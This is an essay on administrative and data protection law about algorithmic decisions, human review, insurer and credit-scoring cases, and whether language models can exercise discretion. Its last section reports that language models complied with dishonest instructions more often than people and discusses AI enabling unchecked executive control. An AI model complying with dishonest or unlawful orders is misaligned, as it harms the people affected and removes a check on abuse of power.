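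A policy that merely requires someone to be present is harder to defend. Green would have agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan and have to approve it before the agency could use the tool. This would probably improve many systems, but it would have to cover later changes too. The housing director bought her tool with a threshold of 70, which might well have won approval, and lowered it afterwards.

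### What a real review requires

English judges objected to rubber-stamping long before AI. Sales cites *Walsh* (1992) on a Home Secretary who acted on other people's advice without making his own decision. Sales suggests that a decision involving an automated system could be lawful if a person's oversight was meaningful and not just "a token gesture", and if that person had the authority and competence to change the result and considered all the relevant data. Data protection regulators have arrived at much the same requirements, though Sales's test is not binding.

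A reviewer needs authority in practice as well as on paper. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers should feel confident that they will not be penalised for overriding a system. An officer has less authority than her job description suggests if her manager questions every grant but never a refusal. The reviewer also has to be able to change the result before it takes effect, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* notes. For example, a tenant facing eviction this week would get little help from an officer who could only reverse a refusal next month.

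A competent reviewer knows what the output means and where it is likely to be wrong. Sales wants courts to ask whether officials considered how accurate the system is in live use, whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how much weight to give facts it leaves out. The rent fund's officers would need to know that the score predicts arrears and ignores most kinds of hardship, but they would not need to understand the code.

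The reviewer also needs the full file. An officer who sees only a name, a score and a recommended refusal has no evidence to check the recommendation against. The DOGE staff who cancelled the humanities grants never read the applications, so they could not have noticed ChatGPT's errors.

Sales does not list time as a separate requirement, but the other requirements depend on it, because someone who has no time to open the file has not considered what is in it.

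How much human review is enough depends on the decision. *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, 2021) argues for more human control when the information is unstructured, it is unclear which law applies, or officials must balance competing rights and interests. Sales suggests that, for some discretionary decisions, the rule against fettering may limit AI to a supporting role, such as flagging cases for a person to examine closely. But flagging also gives the software some power, because a person may never look closely at the cases it does not flag.

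### Article 22 and the UK's 2025 Act

In data protection law, the quality of human review can determine which rules apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 22 still restricted such decisions in October 2026, when Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* linked it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

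Green points out that the word "solely", read literally, lets an organisation escape the restriction by having someone click "approve". European regulators tried to close this loophole in 2018 with guidance that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the ICO took the same view.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now make many more significant decisions entirely by machine, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations,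 obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. UK law is more permissive than EU law about full automation, but its text is clearer that a decision with only token human involvement is still solely automated.

Under both systems, an organisation that provides meaningful review avoids these rules. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* tells employers to either review decisions properly or apply the safeguards. A British employer or council therefore has a reason to overstate how carefully its staff check decisions. If the city claims that its officers really decide, it can deny that tenants have a right under Article 22C to contest an automated decision. If the officers only click "approve", the tenants wrongly lose both that right and a proper review.

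There is some evidence of confusion about when human sign-off counts as a decision. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May, mentions inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and plans a statutory code of practice. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

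Even where the safeguards apply, a right to human intervention after a refusal helps only those who use it. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to request it, and that the harm may occur before anyone responds.

A decision can comply with these rules and still be unlawful under administrative law. For example, an officer could review a file carefully enough to satisfy Article 22A but fetter their discretion by following an instruction never to make exceptions.

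### Testing a review with numbers

Suppose the rent fund's tool recommends 2,400 refusals a year and an officer has to approve each one. The city's log shows that she clears 60 an hour. A typical file contains an application form, bank statements and a letter from the tenant, about 3,000 words in all. At 250 words a minute, it takes 12 minutes to read, so an officer who reads everything can clear at most five an hour.

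Reading all 2,400 files would take 480 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks. At the officer's actual speed, the job takes one week. If the city budgeted for only one week of her time, it must have known that she would not read most of the files. A court could work this out from staffing figures without knowing anything about the tool. Lawyers have made similar calculations about doctors who approve refusals for health insurers.

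Some files take only a minute to review, so speed alone is not conclusive. If an applicant lives outside the city and the fund covers only residents, the officer can stop reading at the address. The city should be able to show how many of its refusals were that simple.

A court could also ask for the override rate, the share of recommendations the officer rejected. Suppose she reversed 12 of the 2,400 refusals, or 0.5%. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. But the override rate might also be low because the tool is very good.

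To find out which, the city could give experienced officers the full files for a random sample of 200 recommended refusals, with plenty of time and without the tool's score or recommendation.

- If they would have paid 20 of the 200 tenants, or 10%, the best estimate for the whole year is 240. The original officer's 12 reversals would then be about 5% of what a proper review would have produced. A sample of this size leaves a wide margin of error, with the true number probably between about 150 and 360, but 12 is far below even the lowest figure.
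- If they would have paid only one of the 200, the best estimate for the year is 12, so the original override rate would be no cause for concern.

Reasonable officers sometimes disagree about hardship, so two of them should read each file separately. If the two often disagree with each other, some of their disagreement with the original officer is ordinary variation that comes with discretion.

A target for overrides would be a mistake. If the city told its officer to reverse 10% of refusals, she could pick files at random without reading any of them. The court should also ask for separate override rates for refusals and grants, since a single rate would have hidden how one-sided the overrides at ICE were.

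A refused tenant doesn't have the city's logs and files, so the ICO's approach helps her by leaving the city to prove that the review was genuine. In judicial review, she would normally need some evidence of rubber-stamping first, unless the city volunteered the figures.

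## Companies that hide decisions behind algorithms

Judicial review is mostly limited to bodies that use public powers. If a bank ran the rent fund's scoring tool, it could reject everyone who scored 55 or more, refuse to hear exceptions and keep the threshold secret, and no court would ask whether it had fettered its discretion. Someone who wants a company to explain a decision has to rely on other law, mainly the company's contracts, the rules for its industry and data protection law. Some of this law creates duties similar to a public body's, but the duties vary a lot by industry and country.

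### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Members can choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs. These plans cover post-acute care, such as recovery in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

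In November 2023, patients and bereaved families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors, followed its estimates regardless of what the patient's own physician recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from them.

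Potter, a critic of the industry, also cites press reports that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of their projected length. For a single 20-day stay, that would leave a margin of about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have had more room for exceptions.

UnitedHealth denies nearly all of this. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). If the plaintiffs are right, the company is attributing decisions made by software to its doctors, which is the reverse of the rent fund case.

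The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure is the share of refusals that were reversed when patients appealed, but the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with 99,800 refusals untested. The tool could be right about nearly all of the untested refusals if patients appealed only the obvious mistakes, but if the appeals were typical, it was wrong in about 90,000 cases. Either way, the insurer would have to pay in only 180 cases, so appeals would give it little reason to fix a bad tool.

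### The claims that survived

Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss in February 2025. At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true, so his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) contains no finding about how UnitedHealth used the tool.

Medicare patients normally have to go through four levels of appeal before suing. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four, but Judge Tunheim excused them from the requirement. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the last level. If so, hardly any case would have reached a court.

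The judge then dismissed five of the lawsuit's seven claims because federal Medicare standards displace state law on the same subject. For example, he could not decide whether UnitedHealth had handled insurance claims in bad faith without deciding whether relying on nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already cover how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions.

The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without adding to the Medicare rules. This is roughly a private version of the rule against improper delegation, except that the company itself named the decision-maker.

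That makes the protection fragile. UnitedHealth could presumably reword the sentence for future members, and an insurer that had never promised human decisions might have got the whole case dismissed. Other state-law claims against Medicare Advantage insurers have also failed. *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* (Hilton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit about how UnitedHealth markets these plans, though that case did not concern AI.

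The contract claims have nonetheless given the plaintiffs access to a lot of evidence. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
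- the performance reviews, pay and discipline of staff who make recommendations about this care
- what UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board said about the tool.

Most of this material goes back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The software may have contributed to that increase, but the finding doesn't separate its effect from that of naviHealth's staff and targets.

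UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. But the plaintiffs need to show what happened when the tool arrived at 17 days and a doctor thought the patient needed 30. Performance reviews are better evidence of that than the code, which would show how the tool arrived at 17.

The plaintiffs' theory of damages also doesn't require them to show that each refusal was medically wrong. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a review by clinicians that they did not get. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth respond with the filed-rate doctrine, a defence that can bar claims that would undo prices filed with a regulator. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose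 their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, notes that the court has not certified a class. Nobody has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

### The Medicare Advantage rule

The federal rules that displaced most of the plaintiffs' claims are fairly protective as written. An insurer must base its decision about whether care is reasonable and necessary on the patient's medical history, their physicians' recommendations and the clinical notes. Before the insurer issues a refusal on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable health professional must review it.

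In February 2024 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care on the basis of the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care.

This rule works much like the duty not to fetter a discretion. An insurer can consider a prediction of 17 days, but it must be willing to change its decision because of the patient's condition on day 17. The rule is stricter in one respect than *British Oxygen*, which requires a department to listen to anyone with something new to say. A Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the individual facts even if the patient is too ill to raise them.

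The insurer also has less freedom than the housing director. She may choose not to pay a tenant in serious hardship, but the insurer has to cover care that meets the test. Its only leeway is in judging whether the care meets it, which German lawyers would call a margin of judgement. The insurer could still use that margin to hide a policy of shorter stays.

The main weakness is enforcement. A patient can appeal her own refusal, but CMS is mostly responsible for dealing with an insurer that ignores the rule across thousands of cases. The part of the rule that lists what insurers must consider also took effect only in 2024, after Lokken was refused care. And because federal standards exist, patients cannot use state laws that require much the same thing. For this reason, Tunheim dismissed claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California laws that essentially required insurers to assess insurance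 claims individually and by reasonable standards.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, another large US insurer, has used a system called PxDx to check treatments against a list of diagnoses for which it will pay. Doctors then sign off the refusals in batches. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

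Patients sued in California that July and repeated the 1.2-second figure in their complaint, but no court has made a finding about it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

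The plaintiffs belonged to plans governed by ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits. ERISA makes those who run a plan fiduciaries, who must follow its terms and act in the members' interests. Under the plaintiffs' plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had followed this term because the plaintiffs themselves said doctors were using the system.

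Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in March 2025. He reasoned in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that Cigna was reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This reading conflicted with the plain words of the plan, and he called it an abuse of discretion even if Cigna was entitled to deference. Like Tunheim, he assumed the allegations were true.

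If the only question were whether a billing code appeared on a list, the speed of the review would matter less, but Cigna could then hardly describe a denial as a doctor's judgement that the treatment was unnecessary.

The ruling treated the six plaintiffs' claims differently:

- **Breach of fiduciary duty** survived for three of them, on the ground that Cigna had allegedly broken the plan's promise about who decides. If they win, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims in future.
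- **Unfair competition** under California law survived for two. A state statute lets only a competent health professional refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and Drozd doubted that anyone could oversee an algorithm in 1.2 seconds per request.
- **Payment of the refused benefits** failed for all six, with permission to try again, because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.

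The California claim survived because ERISA, which displaces many state laws, makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. Medicare law also displaces state laws, but its exceptions are much narrower. A Californian insured through work can therefore rely on the state's requirement that a professional decide, but one on a Medicare Advantage plan probably can't.

Half of the plaintiffs lost their PxDx claims because they could not show that Cigna had used the system on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients always get a separate letter after a PxDx refusal, and that these three had received none. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence. A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned what it was from the ProPublica article in 2023. Drozd held that two of Rentsch's claims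 were too late because of the letter, but he allowed the claim for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed. Cigna had relied on a three-year limit in Rentsch's plan. Drozd held that ERISA's own time limit overrides the plan's for this kind of claim, and that it was not clear that Rentsch had actually known of the alleged breach before 2023. The second holding seems right, since a patient can't tell from a system's name whether a doctor opened the file.

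Rentsch and one other named plaintiff, Samantha Dababneh, remained in the case in August 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 15 October to ask the judge to certify a class, but both sides requested more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### When a credit score is the decision

In the insurance cases, one company both ran the tool and refused to pay. Credit scoring usually splits these roles between two firms. If a bank refuses a loan because of a score, it can say it doesn't know how the credit agency calculated the score, and the agency can say it never refused anyone.

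The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided in December 2023. After a lender turned down a woman in Germany, she asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

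The court had to decide whether calculating a score is an automated "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR or only preparation for one. It held that the calculation is a decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on the score when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is too low.

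The judges were worried that borrowers would be left unprotected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The borrower would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank, which did owe her one, generally would not have the information. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain it on the firm that can. In the American ruling on the humanities grants, Judge McMahon would not let officials pass responsibility to the software they had used. Under *SCHUFA*, the company that produces a score also cannot pass all responsibility to the company that uses it.

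The same reasoning could apply to government tools. For example, the Home Office's grade for visa applicants influenced officers without appearing in their refusal letters. If officers drew strongly on the grade, it would itself count as a decision. But British courts do not have to follow the ruling, because the UK had already left the EU when it was made.

Much depends on what counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of people with low scores clearly relies strongly on the score, but it is less clear whether a bank does so if it also looks at income and refuses 70%. The borrower doesn't have these figures. The agency and the bank also both have a reason to play down the score's importance, because the agency wants to escape Article 22 and the bank wants to appear to use its own judgement.

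### What a company has to explain

Once a score counts as a decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the assessment. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough, so the customer went back to court.

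The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough.

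The court linked this right to the right to contest an automated decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the decision. The duty therefore has much the same purpose as the English duty to give reasons in *Doody*.

A refused tenant might receive this kind of explanation: "With one fewer missed payment, you would have scored 52 and received a grant." She could then check whether she missed that payment, but she would not learn that the director had moved the threshold. An explanation of how a company used someone's data can satisfy the court's test even if it leaves out why the company chose the rule.

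The court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret, but the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Companies therefore cannot refuse disclosure just by citing secrecy, as Idaho's officials tried to do. The customer may still get only a partial explanation and has to trust that the authority understood the rest.

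### Uber's deactivated drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged unusual behaviour. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply, because employees on a specialist risk team had investigated before closing the accounts. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

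The appeal judges thought the limited human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not adequately explained what its reviewers did or what qualified them to do it, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deciding. Uber also argued that disclosing more would reveal trade secrets and help cheats avoid detection, but the court thought this did not justify withholding the information from drivers. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions. In a companion ruling the same day, it held that drivers could also get information about the automated systems Uber used to allocate rides and set fares.

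The Uber and Cigna cases differed mainly in who had the burden of proof. The Dutch judges expected Uber to show that its reviewers had really made the decisions, and ruled against it when it couldn't. In California, three patients lost because they had no evidence to rebut Cigna's account of its own letters. The company nearly always has the records, so the Dutch approach is better at exposing human review that is only nominal.

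Uber did not promptly give the drivers an explanation after they won. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not complied with the ruling for two of the drivers.

### Contractors on public systems

Many public bodies pay companies to build their tools, and some pay them to run the whole service. If a company only supplies the software, the legal position is fairly simple because the public body still makes the decisions and owes the duties. The plaintiffs in Arkansas and Idaho sued their states and did not need to establish what the suppliers owed them. The housing director is also responsible for refusals that come from a tool she bought.

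The public body may then have a claim against the supplier. In August 2026 Maryland's attorney general sued Optum, part of UnitedHealth, alleging that it had defrauded the state's Medicaid programme by supplying a faulty computer system (Minemyer, 2026, *Maryland sues Optum over 'defective' computer system*). So far these are only allegations. Such a lawsuit enforces the state's bargain, so a patient harmed by a faulty system would normally need her own claim. A public body that got the harsh system it ordered would have no reason to sue.

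The law is less settled when a contractor decides individual cases. The US Constitution binds a company only if its conduct counts as the state's. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract was acting for the state, which owed them medical care and could not escape that duty by hiring a contractor. *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999) involved private insurers that withheld payment for injured workers' treatment while reviewers checked whether it was necessary. Pennsylvania law allowed this and regulated it closely, but the Court held that the insurers were making their own decisions, so the workers had no constitutional claim against them.

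Medicare Advantage insurers fall between private companies and public bodies, because they provide a public benefit under federal rules. UnitedHealth argued in *Lokken* that the patients should have sued the government instead. Judge Tunheim disagreed and decided that the company was a proper defendant, but he did not hold that it owed its members the duties of a public body.

Under English law, a private organisation can face judicial review if it exercises enough public power, and the Human Rights Act binds companies when they perform "functions of a public nature". Courts have sometimes read that phrase narrowly. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords held by three votes to two that a company was not performing a public function when it housed an elderly woman in a care home at the council's expense. Parliament reversed the result for publicly arranged care the following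 year but did not change the general test.

If the city hired a company to run the rent fund, a tenant who was refused money would do best to challenge the city. The statute gives the decision to the housing director. Unless it also lets her delegate to a company, the refusals would be unlawful, however carefully the company made them. If the statute does allow delegation, the tenant would have to argue that awarding public money under a statutory test is a public function. That argument is stronger than the one that failed in *YL*.

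When a city uses a contractor's automated tool to make decisions, a person affected by one may find it harder to discover what the company did. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers information that a contractor holds on behalf of a public authority, but not everything in the contractor's files. The person's access to a log showing that someone changed the tool's threshold might depend on whether the contract made that log the city's record. A city that wants to answer for its contractor's work should require the contractor to keep old versions of the tool and hand over the logs on request.

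## Whether anti-fettering duties can constrain more capable AI

The rent fund's scoring tool is easy to criticise because nothing a tenant writes can change her score. Suppose the city replaces it with a large language model, a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can read documents and write replies. In the system instruction, the city explains what the fund is for and tells the model to refuse most tenants who have been in arrears before, unless their circumstances justify an exception. The model reads a tenant's whole file, finds a letter from her employer about two months of failed payroll, asks for her latest payslip and pays her.

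Courts developed the duty not to fetter discretion so that decision-makers would not ignore letters like that one. Older software was an obvious target because it could respond only to facts its designers had foreseen. If a model's answer really depends on the individual case, the duty may hardly restrict its use.

### The argument from flexibility

The city could defend its model by comparing it with the officer who approved 60 refusals an hour. Under *British Oxygen*, a public body must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The officer had no time to open most of the files, while the model can read all 3,000 words of each one. It can also look for hardship that a tenant did not think to mention, which helps people who write badly or don't know what counts.

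The city could test whether the employer's letter affects the model's decisions by adding it to 200 refused applications and running them again. If 150 results changed, the letter would clearly matter. If none did, the letter would have no effect on the model's decisions, even if its output discussed the payroll failure sympathetically. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the city should run each file several times.

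Sales quotes a court's 1962 statement that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". A model that reads every file seems less likely than a points table to neglect those merits. Sales also sees an idealistic case for AI, which might let the state treat people according to their own circumstances instead of as members of a category.

Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, is more doubtful that data can individualise decisions. She contrasts automated decisions with the use of vemurafenib, a cancer drug that works only on tumours with a particular mutation. Doctors test each patient for the mutation before prescribing the drug. A system that predicts from a tenant's age and payment history that she will fall behind again puts her in a smaller group than older systems did, but nobody checks whether she resembles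 the rest of the group.

A language model partly escapes this objection because it can consider the employer's letter, which is evidence about this tenant. If the statute allowed a model to decide and nobody had restricted what it could consider, a court would struggle to find that the model had fettered the discretion. The court could much more easily find that the hurried officer had done so.

### Evaluative judgement in 2026

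Much of the legal writing on this subject concerns less capable software. Sales draws on Jennifer Cobbe's 2019 article for the point that courts may find automated systems unsuitable for discretion that must be exercised case by case, if the algorithm is not sensitive enough. He draws on Marion Oswald's 2018 article for the point that officials must stay willing to consider relevant facts that the algorithm was not trained to handle. Both objections weaken as systems miss fewer relevant facts.

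Other writers are more optimistic. Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, has argued that a highly automated state could satisfy existing US administrative law and might carry out the wishes of elected institutions more faithfully than human officials do. He worries more that such a state would lack empathy. Covilla thinks AI can exercise some discretion, but would still require a decision to rest on sufficient information and come with reasons. He sees language models mainly as a way to help officials with drafting and routine work.

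In his November 2025 lecture, Sales said that some decisions need an evaluative judgement, such as whether a person is "of good character" or a "danger to the community". He thought AI was not well adapted to making them, "certainly at the moment". The surrounding passage describes programs that apply rigid criteria. This description fits a points table much better than it fits AI as the lecture defines it, which includes systems that analyse situations and produce answers their programmers cannot foresee.

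The remark is out of date in December 2026 as a claim about what software can take in. Current models can read a long immigration file, pick out the evidence on each side and write a reasoned assessment of someone's character. It is harder to tell whether the assessment is any good. The clearest evidence of progress in AI comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs and computer programs. Whether someone is a "danger to the community" is partly checkable, because some people whom officials release go on to hurt somebody, but there is no checkable answer to whether someone has "good character".

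A blind review like the one for the rent fund's officer would also be a fair test of the model. If the model's decisions differed from those of experienced officers no more than the officers' decisions differed from each other, and the differences didn't mainly affect one group, it would be hard to call the model ill adapted to the task. Someone could still object that Parliament wanted a person to make the judgement.

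### When the statute names a person

The rent-fund statute gives the decision to the housing director, and a model's skill at reading files does not change that. *Carltona* allows officials to decide in a minister's name, but it may not extend to software. Williams thinks public bodies will find it difficult to justify relying exclusively on an algorithm unless primary legislation requires it. In the humanities grants case, the judge wrote of DOGE's use of short descriptions and a yes-or-no prompt that "nothing in the authorizing statute permitted it" (quoted in Techdirt, 2026).

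The objection that the wrong decision-maker acted is sound, but a legislature can remove it with one clause, as Australia and Britain have done for some computer decisions. The law on fettering would then matter more, because people challenging a decision could no longer raise that objection.

Putting a person back into the process may not solve the problem. Williams discusses *Bridges* (2020), in which the English Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The lower court had been impressed that two people, including a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The appeal judges were not, partly because people also misidentify faces, and partly because the force had not checked for itself whether the software might be biased. *Bridges* concerned the duty to consider equality, not fettering, but the rent fund could have the same weakness,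 because an officer who approves the model's decisions may not know that its instruction makes exceptions almost impossible.

### An exception that almost nobody can get

A model can be open to the facts of a case only as far as its system instruction allows. Suppose the housing director, short of money again, writes that the model must refuse tenants with earlier arrears but may make an exception for "exceptional hardship". Hardship counts as exceptional only if:

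- the tenant could not have foreseen it
- it was wholly outside her control
- an independent professional confirmed it in writing within the last 14 days
- she has shown that nobody could lend her the money.

Each condition sounds reasonable, and the policy clearly has exceptions. The example below uses invented percentages and considers 100 tenants with earlier arrears whom experienced officers would pay if they applied the statute to the full file.

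| Condition | Share of the remaining tenants who meet it | Tenants left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not have foreseen it | 60% | 60 |
| Wholly outside her control | 50% | 30 |
| Recent professional letter | 20% | 6 |
| Proof that nobody could lend | 25% | 1.5 |

Only one or two of the 100 tenants get a grant. The model still reads the other files in full. It writes each refused tenant a courteous letter that discusses the payroll failure, expresses sympathy and explains that she has not shown that her relatives were unable to help. Every letter looks like the product of individual consideration.

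An expert with access to the system could delete conditions from the instruction and run the files again. If the percentages stayed the same, dropping the requirement for a professional letter would raise the number of grants from 1.5 to 7.5, and dropping the requirement for proof about lending would raise it to 6. Dropping both would raise it to 30. So 28 or 29 of the 100 tenants met both conditions about hardship and were refused only because they lacked the required evidence. The other 70 failed at least one of the first two conditions.

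English courts have dealt before with an exception that existed only on paper. In 1999, the Court of Appeal considered North West Lancashire Health Authority's policy of paying for gender reassignment surgery only where there was an overriding clinical need. The authority did not really accept that the surgery was an effective treatment for an illness, so it was hard to see how anyone could qualify, and the court treated the policy as a blanket ban. A judge could take the same view of the director's instruction, but the claimant would need to see its text and, ideally, the number of exceptions the model had made.

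The DOGE prompt was much cruder, since it asked only whether a project related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy was "#DEI". The prompt also left out facts about the grantees. One plaintiff McMahon describes, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft. She alleged that the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her university job. DOGE cancelled the grant before the year began. A far more capable model given the same short description and question could not have considered her leave either.

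### One instruction in every case

If the director told 40 officers to apply her four conditions, some would do so eagerly, but others might interpret them generously, ask for the order in writing or ring a housing charity. If one model handles every application, a change made on Friday evening applies to every case on Monday.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) applies this concern to the whole US government. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory hold that the president must control all executive power. *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2023) describes these supporters' ideal as a command-and-control structure in which orders flow from the top. Rozenshtein, who used to work at the Justice Department, thinks such control has always been impossible in practice because the executive branch has nearly three million employees, who can delay orders, misread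 them or quietly resist.

He argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation. The model could apply the president's presumed views to matters he had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. Staff could occasionally show him a sample of its decisions to confirm that it still reflected his views.

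Rozenshtein says existing tools are good enough for this, but his main example is much more modest than deciding permits. DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. The humanities grants are a better example, because one prompt affected more than a thousand projects. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) acknowledges that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

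They also explain why human subordinates are harder to command than AI systems. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, and those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Employees also have moral and political commitments, and some leak information. By default, AI systems would have none of these reasons to resist, and their developers would build them to keep government secrets. In the cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models also complied with dishonest instructions far more often than people did. Developers can train a model to refuse some orders, but an agency that dislikes the refusals may be able to buy a different model.

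Resistance by officials isn't always good. In ICE's New York office, officers began ignoring the tool's recommendations to release people months before headquarters removed those recommendations. An elected government with a lenient policy may have as much trouble with its staff as one with a harsh policy. Coglianese hopes algorithms will serve elected institutions more faithfully, while Rozenshtein fears perfect presidential control, but they are largely discussing the same property. Whether it is welcome depends on what else restrains the person giving the orders.

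The duty not to fetter discretion does little to limit central control. A minister may give every official the same policy, as long as the officials remain willing to make exceptions. If the director's instruction left a real chance of an exception, it could lawfully turn thousands of likely grants into likely refusals overnight. The duty protects each tenant's chance to be heard, but it does not require the 40 officers to hold different views.

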